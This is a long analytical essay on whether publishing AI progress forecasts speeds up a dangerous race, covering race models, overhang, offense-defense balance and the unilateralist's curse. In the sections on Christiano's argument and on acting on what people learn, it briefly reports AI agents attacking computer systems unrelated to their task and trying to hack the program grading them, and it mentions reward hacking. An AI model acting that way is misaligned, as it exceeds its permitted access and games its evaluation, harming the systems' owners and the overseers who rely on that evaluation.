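*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest performance wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

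A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for enmity. If *η* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *η* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a team that abandons all its precautions gains only 1 in performance.

The teams settle on safety levels where no team would do better by changing only its own. Those levels depend on what the teams know.

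If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*ηn*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

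If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they expect to lose unless they cut corners, and their lack of precautions matters only if they win. With two teams, the safety level is *s* = *x*/(1 + *η*), again up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *η*)*s*. The leader can therefore prevent a challenge only by keeping *s* at or below Δ/*η*. If the runner-up is very close, the leader has to abandon nearly all its precautions.

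The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with maximum enmity (*η* = 1):

| Importance of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Public information is more dangerous in the lower rows because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than both weak. With private information, a reckless team wins only if its rival is also weak. Doubling *μ* cuts the chance that both are weak to about a quarter of its previous value, but only roughly halves the chance that they are close.

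Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard because the teams would be better off not knowing. But they also found that public information reduces the danger when enmity is low and capability matters little. With *η* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56% with private information to 42% with public information.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but let the weaker performer sometimes win. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. If one state's performance is *d* higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

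1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite and the slightest lead guarantees victory.

Learning about a rival can make a state more or less careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, *η* is 0.9 and *μ* is 1.44. Suppose the race is perfectly decisive and the leader's capability is 1. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 1/1.9, so the chance of disaster is 47% whatever its rival's capability. If both learn that the rival's capability is 0.95, the leader's safety level falls to 0.05/0.9 and the chance of disaster rises to 94%. If they learn instead that the rival's capability is 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

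Luck makes the bad outcome less likely, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. Suppose two states know they are evenly matched. If one lowers its safety level *s* by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. This raises its expected payoff by *ηsmε*/4, while the extra risk lowers it by *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*ηm*). With *η* at 0.9, both states choose complete safety until *m* passes about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and to 0.11 when *m* is 20.

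The overall result therefore depends on decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, the race is safe in all three information cases because competitors gain too little from cutting corners. At intermediate levels, private information is the most dangerous. Public information is the most dangerous only at high levels, above about 6 in the main example. Ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is never more dangerous than private information.

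Private information is worse in the middle range because states that know only their own capability respond slowly to a fall in decisiveness. They expect a typical rival to be some way ahead or behind, so a little more luck hardly changes their chances. States that know they are evenly matched have much more reason to back off.

The extra danger from public information can also be small. In the perfectly decisive case, with the main example's values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. The gap is much larger when capability matters more.

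Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate these effects. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate public information might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, so the case only weakly supports the idea that a visible gap makes rivals relax. Sputnik better illustrates the opposite effect. Its launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them, and they launched their own satellite within four months.

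### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In both models so far, only the winner's precautions matter. That is a strong assumption for AI, since a lab that comes second may still build something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by weighting the winner's safety level by *γ* and the loser's by 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is between 0.5 and 1.

The more the loser's choices count, the more dangerous the race becomes in all three information cases. A state that takes precautions still loses just as much performance, but it now gets only part of the benefit. When nobody knows any capabilities and *η* is 0.9, giving the two sides' choices equal weight reduces the safety level each chooses by 45%, unless it was already at the maximum. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, and weaker states take more risks.

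Discovering a large gap is therefore less reassuring. In the perfectly decisive example, the rival with a capability of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which does no harm because the rival loses. If the rival's technology could cause a disaster even though it lost, the leader's caution would not be enough to make the race safe.

### When rivals can speed up or slow down

A team in these models can respond to bad news by taking fewer precautions, but it can't hire more researchers or buy more chips. The models can therefore show whether information makes the race more dangerous, but not whether it makes AI arrive sooner.

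*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the lab has made a breakthrough and bring forward its next training run. The most advanced labs lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they are less likely to publish. A sensible rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of a breakthrough.

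In a numerical example, 70% of labs with evidence of danger have reached an important milestone, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that a lab has reached it. With a modest reward for reporting, 18% of the labs that have reached the milestone publish a warning, compared with 28% of those that haven't, so the chance that a lab publishing a warning has reached it is exactly 60%. The rival then speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly because defenders act on them. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings do more harm than good. If labs can also warn defenders confidentially, in the modest-reward case the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the risk falls by more than six times as much.

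Ding proves that if a lab's only gain from warning people is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, its warnings must reduce that risk on average. Otherwise it would have kept quiet. This result offers independent forecasters little reassurance, because a warning may bring them attention or funding, and they don't lose customers if a lab's rival speeds up.

Some evidence suggests that labs respond to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours clearly redirected the lab's work, but a rumour that somebody has solved a problem is more like a demonstration than a forecast. There is weaker evidence that labs respond to warnings. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased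 Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software flaws, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted security specialists access to its models. But the programme had existed since February, and public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Information may also help rivals slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can match their pace to that of safety research, which advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If a firm can hide new models for a time *L* before releasing them, it can secretly build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can sustain mutual restraint only if *L* is short enough. When the risk is low, they won't hold back even if *L* is short, and when it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long *L* is. The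 result therefore supports revealing internal progress before release, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also found that faster information can backfire when firms don't trust each other. In this case, each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Both might still be willing to stop at the same moment, but faster news tempts each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. In one example, simultaneous stopping fails once the average delay in detecting a stop drops below about 2.3 units of time. Stopping first and trusting the other firm to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about 0.6. Between those two delays neither approach works, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none.

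### Openness about methods, capabilities and goals

Developers can be open about some things and secretive about others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concluded that openness about safety techniques and organisations' goals was probably good, partly because outsiders could contribute to safety work and supervise plans. Openness about source code, science and "possibly capability" worried him more, because it could leave developers so evenly matched that none could win while using a safety method that caused any delay.

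The hesitation about capability makes sense. Sharing code or a scaling law helps followers catch up, whereas sharing test results mostly reveals how far behind they already are. In the race models, knowing the size of that gap can make developers either more or less careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much more optimistic about sharing science. In Gan's illustrative model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would also take 69 months, even without a rule. None could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the labs' models, so each would bear the full risk it created.

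The two conclusions differ because Gan assumes complete and instant sharing, which leaves no lead to compete for. Partial sharing brings labs closer but still lets one win narrowly, which is the most dangerous situation in the model Bostrom co-wrote. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. A scaling law published by one lab is a clear case of partial sharing, so Bostrom's concern applies to it better than Gan's result does.

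### What public forecasts reveal about rivals

Most timelines contain much less information than the race models assume. In the public information case, every competitor knows exactly how capable its rivals are. A timeline usually covers the whole field, is uncertain by years and doesn't identify the leader. It may only persuade all developers that everyone is further along than they thought. In these models, adding the same amount to every team's capability doesn't change the gaps between them, so the leader chooses the same level of safety.

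A timeline could still make the race more dangerous by changing what developers think is at stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the cost of losing as part of enmity, so states that don't hate each other can still have high enmity if the technology is powerful enough. A forecast that the winner will gain enormous power could therefore lead competitors to take fewer precautions, whatever they know about each other. Vance's worry about pausing while China continued was about the cost of losing.

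Forecasts might also make the race seem more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states probably see a race as highly decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about the key technical facts. They warn that unfounded hype could therefore increase risk, and they give the excitement about large language models in 2023 as an example. That excitement now looks better founded than they thought. A well-founded forecast could have the same effect, and so could a scaling law, because it makes the return on extra computing power more predictable. A forecast might have the opposite effect if it stressed how unpredictable the route to advanced AI is.

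Publications that name developers or countries are closer to the public information case. Epoch AI's data show that far more of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States than to China. If computing power is a good guide to capability, then in the race models a gap that large should encourage caution. But a real government that sees it is behind can spend more to catch up, which those models don't allow.

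OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other, as their same-day refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggest. An exact comparison between the two is more likely to encourage them to cut corners. Another public chart of their released models would add little to that comparison. They know much less about each other's unreleased models, but even with METR's assessment of Anthropic, a rival would have had to guess how far ahead the company was.

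## Weighing faster development against better understanding

Information about AI progress can speed up development and also help people prepare for it. In 2023, Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, and was encouraging that team to publish more of what it learned about models' abilities and limits. He accepted that this might attract investment in AI, but made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

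Christiano mainly discussed tests of agents, systems that use a language model to work through a task in many steps. But he also wanted people to understand how AI's abilities were likely to change, so most of his argument applies to forecasts too. It applies less well to scaling laws, since he wasn't defending the publication of better ways to train models.

His argument has four premises:

1. When people understand AI better, developers and governments take more precautions.
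2. Extra excitement adds little speed, because the people keenest on scaling up AI already push so hard that they get diminishing returns.
3. Early progress uses up gains that would otherwise come later, so some of the lost time comes back.
4. Time is worth more later, when researchers have dangerous systems to study and governments are paying attention.

### The arithmetic of acceleration

The last two premises lead to a simple calculation. Suppose a publication moves AI progress forward by one day now. Let *r* be the number of days regained later through slower progress, and *v* the value of a later day compared with a present one. The net effect, measured in present days, is

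*rv* − 1.

For work on agents, Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems would be about twice as useful for safety research as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the day lost and the half day regained cancel out exactly. Other values give very different answers:

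| Days regained (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The top row covers the case where early acceleration compounds, so that losing one day now means losing another quarter of a day later. In that case, the result is worse if later time is highly valuable.

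Christiano's range for *r* includes values that imply anything from a clear loss to a clear gain, so the calculation doesn't show whether acceleration is harmful. He thought faster progress had probably been good for safety until about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and had since become harmful, but less harmful than it looked.

His case for publishing therefore depends mostly on how much good the better understanding does. Suppose that regained time halves the harm from acceleration, and that the benefits are five to ten times the harm that remains. If no time were regained, the benefits would still be 2.5 to 5 times the harm, and publishing would still be worthwhile. But if better understanding were only a tenth as useful as he thought, the original ratio would fall to between 0.5 and 1, and the benefits would at best equal the harm.

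### Whether excitement had run its course

Christiano gave several reasons to expect that publishing would speed up AI development only a little. The people most responsible for progress already knew their own models well. Those who wanted to scale up as fast as possible were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so recruiting more enthusiasts would help them less and less. He thought policy responded more to clear evidence and consensus.

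Spending has grown enormously since 2023, so investors were much further from their limit than he implied. But publishing may still have had little effect, as in Sevilla's defence of Epoch AI, because products such as ChatGPT were much more persuasive.

He also didn't worry about speeding up agents in particular because he considered them an unusually safe kind of AI. They worked in steps that people could read and check. He thought they might become about as useful as humans before they showed any serious reward hacking (gaming the measure used to score them). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that developers would soon train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would make them harder to check.

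Habryka's prediction has held up better. Reinforcement learning became the standard way to train reasoning models after o1. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Agents kept improving by reasoning in steps and using tools, as Christiano expected, but this hasn't made them safe.

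### Whether early progress uses up later gains

The argument that time lost to faster development comes back later depends on overhang, meaning easy progress left for later. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, holding back progress leads to a later surge only if the restraint ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up. When researchers withhold information, other people's ignorance holds back progress, and a single impressive product could suddenly end that ignorance.

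Christiano thought agents were a likely case. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and if they were investing only millions in agents, a little extra money could produce a large jump. He thought it would be safer to make those easy improvements early. Similarly, he argued that a lab that buys every available chip gets an immediate boost, but the next boost has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

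Critics doubt that progress catches up so easily. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause in large training runs would reduce demand for chips, research, infrastructure and staff all at once. Developers would have to rebuild these before they could catch up, and some steps depend on others. A commenter replies that chips would keep improving anyway. If three new generations were each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power after the pause. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, concludes that there are none. Most of this debate concerns bans. Withholding a forecast would hold back far less investment than a ban, so it would leave a smaller overhang.

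Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides a way to estimate how much time comes back. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Capability *F* grows at the rate

*φ*(*F*) × (computing power used for research)^½,

where *φ*(*F*) rises as better AI makes research more productive. Computing power quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research at any given level of capability. After a 12-month pause at the start, a lab would resume at twice its old speed. The equation implies that it would finish only about five months late.

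The same equation gives a value for *r*. By the end of the 18 months, the lab has eight times as much computing power and works about 2.8 times as fast at any given level of capability. An advance that saves one day at the start saves only about a third of a day at the end, so *r* is about 0.65. An advance made six months before the end saves about 0.7 of a day, so *r* is about 0.3. These results support Christiano's guess slightly more for early advances and much less for later ones.

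They also help with the objection that momentum makes early acceleration compound. In Gan's equation, AI that speeds up AI research doesn't cause compounding, because a lab that jumps one day ahead on a steepening path still arrives at most one day early. Compounding requires a lasting change in the resources behind AI, which the equation rules out by assuming that computing power grows at a fixed rate. If a publication persuades investors to pay for a new chip factory, the factory will speed up progress for years, and *r* could be negative.

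Christiano made the same distinction. Speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI forward by one day, so he reasoned that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. He put it above zero for software and well below zero for better or more plentiful hardware. His figure of 0.5 was for agents, which are software. A forecast that excites investors mainly brings in money for chips and data centres, so 0.5 is probably too high for it.

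There is little direct evidence about *r*. A researcher at AI Impacts told Christiano that preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies had found no sign that a large advance slowed the progress that followed, which would put *r* close to zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) illustrates how progress could slow once later gains have been used up. It combined METR's time horizons with OpenAI's forecasts of its spending to 2030, and found that slower growth in computing power would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

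No such slowdown is visible yet. If the time horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it will reach a working month during 2027. The 2025 forecast explicitly left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up its own development.

### Whether later time is worth more

Habryka doubted that gaining time later could justify speeding up AI now. In Ajeya Cotra's 2023 survey of AI safety specialists, he leaned towards supporting research on AI's abilities but was more confident that slowing AI down was good. He wasn't persuaded that the world of 2023 was especially well placed to handle very powerful AI. If a day of delay is worth the same whenever it comes, *v* is 1, and regaining Christiano's half day for each day lost still leaves a net loss of half a day.

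Events since then support Christiano on this premise. *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that before GPT-3, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly worked on theory. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that pausing made little sense even in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares trying to make AI safe by studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are so informative that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

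Amodei has a stake in this conclusion. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and built its lead during the years when Amodei considered slowing down pointless. But his claim about research is still plausible. In 2023, nobody could have studied a swarm of agents attacking a grader, because no such swarm existed.

In Gan's model, an extra month is worth more early in development than near the end. Its value is the safety knowledge gained multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of running the current AI for that month. Early on, the lessons protect every later system, and the AI in use is still fairly safe. If the lab then resumes at its old pace, a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. After about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the current AI is already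 dangerous and little danger lies ahead for the pause to reduce.

The answer changes if early lessons go out of date. Gan tested a year-long pause in which safety research became three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applied by then. The best time to begin the pause was a little after month nine, but waiting until then reduced the final risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts more weight on time late in this period, because the AI would be smart enough to help with safety and governance, and going too fast would be more dangerous. Gan took the 75% and 18-month figures from the group's example, so the two don't disagree about the overall danger.

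These results compare months within a short and dangerous period, whereas Christiano and Amodei compared that period with the years before it. Both comparisons may be right, in which case time was worth little in 2020, is worth a great deal at the start of the dangerous period, and may be worth less near its end.

A researcher in 2023 could hope to trade a rather unproductive day for part of a much more useful one later. For anyone publishing in late 2026, those useful days have nearly arrived if the AI Futures Project's timelines are about right. There is also less time left to regain what is lost. With Gan's *r* of 0.3 for the last six months and a *v* of 1, accelerating progress by a day is a net loss of 0.7 of a day. Christiano's calculation therefore favored acceleration more when he made it than it does now, and a publisher today needs larger benefits to justify the same speedup.

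### Whether people act on what they learn

Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will protect them poorly. For example, a lab decides how much to spend on security by estimating what a thief could do with the model. A cautious lab can also fail if it wrongly assumes that its AI can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments would respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities unless a major accident came first. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the overall risk by tens of percent.

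Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that people needed to see what AI could do, but doubted that they had a workable plan for what to do next. He feared that labs would train away the warning signs or carry on despite them, and that tests would give false reassurance. He would rather have put the effort into strict limits on AI straight away, and had no idea whether funding more tests would do good overall.

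There are many more plans now. In July 2026, according to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project responded with four options, one of which would adjust limits on research computing power based on measured AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access.

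These proposals partly answer Soares, since someone who learns that AI is dangerous can now build on them. But no government has yet shown that it can slow frontier AI safely, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

It is also unclear how much public information contributed to these plans. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. One is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, which he could see inside his own company. The other is the attack by OpenAI's agents, the sort of accident that Christiano had set aside as an exception. Public analysis played some part, since Amodei links to METR's investigation when he describes the attack.

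### Whether another forecast would change a decision

People who accept that understanding matters may still doubt that another timeline forecast adds much to it. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that surveys and expert statements had already made powerful AI this century a respectable possibility, and that slightly better evidence was unlikely to persuade the remaining sceptics. He also argued that advance notice did not help much. He and his colleagues had correctly expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but they still had to wait for each system to appear before they could work out many of its risks. In his view, most useful work, such as improving risk assessment and getting regulation started, made sense on any reasonable timeline.

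Brundage made an exception for extremes, such as one year versus 100. A reader added that dates also matter for expensive or slow projects. If the chance of powerful AI within ten years doubles, it can be worth spending twice as much on a measure that only helps if powerful AI arrives by then. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is much less useful if powerful AI will probably arrive in 20.

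In 2025, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier development, argued that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. Some people had dropped promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 in favour of faster but worse ones, as if nothing counted after the median forecast date. A critic replied that most powerful people still didn't expect dramatic AI within the decade, and that well-founded forecasts had already helped get governments' attention.

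Brundage's argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because his exception has become the normal case. When forecasters disagreed about whether powerful AI would come in 2040 or 2060, officials could do the same things either way. If the disagreement is between 2027 and 2032, the date could determine whether there is time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. But this strengthens the case for publishing a forecast only if the forecast can narrow the range. One more opinion that AI will be important soon would add very little, and might still excite an investor who hadn't been paying attention.

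### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more systematic way to compare harms and benefits. They ask whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps those trying to stop them. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. The same is true of defenders, who also need an effective solution and the resources to implement it.

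A publication most helps readers who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which readers fall in it depends on what the author releases. A new scientific insight mainly helps strong research groups, which can write their own code. Releasing code helps weaker groups, and releasing a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

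Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying the habits of computer security, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social life, which is harder to fix than software. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

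Their framework covers deliberate misuse but leaves out arms races, acceleration and the wider benefits of science. Its questions can still be applied to forecasts if we treat developers who might move too fast as the attackers, and regulators and safety researchers as the defenders. A training recipe then resembles one of their nuclear examples, a design for a uranium centrifuge, which helps someone build a bomb but not a better bunker to protect against one. A time horizon chart is more balanced, since a company and a regulator learn the same thing from it.

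Investors may be able to use a forecast sooner than governments can. An investor can buy shares the same afternoon, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. A published forecast is also especially useful to an investor who has plenty of money but little ability to make one alone. Officials also have little ability to make forecasts alone, but they can benefit from a published one only if it arrives early enough for them to act.

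Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, rather than use the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. By that standard, a forecaster can't dismiss the risk just because one more chart will hardly affect investment. The standard applies to the benefits too. A single chart will rarely change a law, but officials would know much less about AI if every forecaster stopped publishing.

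## The unilateralist's curse in decisions to publish

A group that carefully weighs the harms and benefits of publishing a forecast can still misjudge them. When several groups could publish it, the unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because the most enthusiastic group decides for all of them and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Honest mistakes can cause this even if nobody is selfish or biased, as long as enough people are able to publish.

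Bostrom and colleagues, who named the curse, compare it to a problem in auctions. Even if bidders' estimates of an item's worth are accurate on average, the winner is usually someone whose estimate was too high.

### The model

Suppose *N* groups can each take an action, such as publishing a forecast, whose value to the world, *V*, is unknown. Each group makes an estimate that equals *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and average zero, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*.

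If *V* is negative, a group rightly holds back when its error is smaller than −*V*, which happens with probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* groups hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one acts is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues give the errors a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, a group acts wrongly only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation. *F*(1) is about 0.841, so a single group has a 16% chance of doing so. With four equally reliable groups, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.841^4, or about 50%.

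The same formula, with the sign of *V* reversed, gives the chance that somebody publishes a result that would do good:

| Groups able to publish | Chance that someone publishes a harmful result (*V* = −1) | Chance that someone publishes a beneficial result (*V* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | Nearly 100% |

Having more than one group has some value, because any one of them can also release something useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about governments. If one state finds and shares a way to handle the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), others are likely to adopt it. But nearly all of this benefit comes from the first few groups. Going from four groups to ten adds almost nothing to the chance of a beneficial publication but adds 32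 percentage points to the chance of a harmful one.

### Setting a higher bar

Groups can avoid most of the harm by requiring more than a barely positive estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case in which the true values of possible actions also follow a standard normal distribution and every group uses the same threshold. If only one group can act, it should act on any estimate above zero. If two groups can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should require one above 1.

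The reason is that a group's decision matters only if none of the others publish. In this example, half of the variation in estimates comes from error, so a lone group with an estimate of 1 should expect a true value of 0.5. If three other groups have studied the same question and their estimates were all below 1, the expected value falls to zero. A group can make this correction without talking to the others if it knows roughly how many there are.

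The higher threshold blocks few beneficial results. With a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of four groups publishes a result with a value of −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while there is still a 94% chance that at least one publishes a result with a value of 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the usual version of the curse applies only to people who don't take it into account. It considers a simplified case in which a paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world and each researcher's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If the paper is bad and 15 researchers all act on their impressions, at least one of them will publish it 99% of the time.

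Perfectly rational researchers would do better, but not by all staying silent. If everyone always stayed silent, a researcher could learn nothing from the others' silence and would again have reason to trust a favourable impression. In the essay's solution, each researcher with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. A bad paper then comes out about 43% of the time and a good one about 82%. Talking to each other would help far more than reasoning well alone, because researchers who could hold a majority vote would approve a bad paper only about 2% of the time.

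Real people fall between these extremes. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants usually acted alone too often, because they went ahead when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. AI forecasting is a small field in which many people believe the stakes are enormous, so the curse may be weaker there than the basic model suggests.

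### Deliberation and deference

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone become reluctant enough to cancel out the curse. They can follow it by raising their threshold for acting, or by deliberating together, sharing data and arguments before anybody decides.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time. The chance that none of them acts wrongly is 35%. If criticism from inside and outside reduces each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to 74%. The essay also notes that people tend to favour their own ideas, which is a good reason to get the criticism from someone else.

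Deliberating about whether to publish information is difficult because consulting people spreads it. This is a serious problem for a lab with an unpublished training method, but much less so for a timeline forecast, since showing a draft to a dozen other forecasters reveals little that they couldn't work out themselves.

The third remedy is deference, in which people keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person, would remove the curse, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic. A majority vote works better because it also cancels out some individual errors. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium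 held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. When people can't communicate at all, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly.

It isn't clear who should have a vote. If only people able to take an action can vote on it, the vote leaves out anyone who decided long ago that the action was harmful and so never acquired the ability. In AI forecasting, someone who believes that publishing timelines speeds up AI development is unlikely to become a timeline forecaster, so a vote among forecasters would probably favour publication too much.

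Outsiders are hard to include in the decision because they can't judge whether to release a secret unless they learn it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point this out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, and suggest that the experts imagine what outsiders would choose if they knew the secret. For most forecasts, a simpler solution is to ask a safety researcher or an official whether that type of publication is wise, which they can judge without seeing the unpublished numbers.

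### Whether forecasts fit the model

The curse is most dangerous when nobody can undo the action. In 1859, Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist can release dangerous technical information just as permanently. Publishing a better training method is also irreversible, since developers who had read the Chinchilla paper could not unlearn how much data to use.

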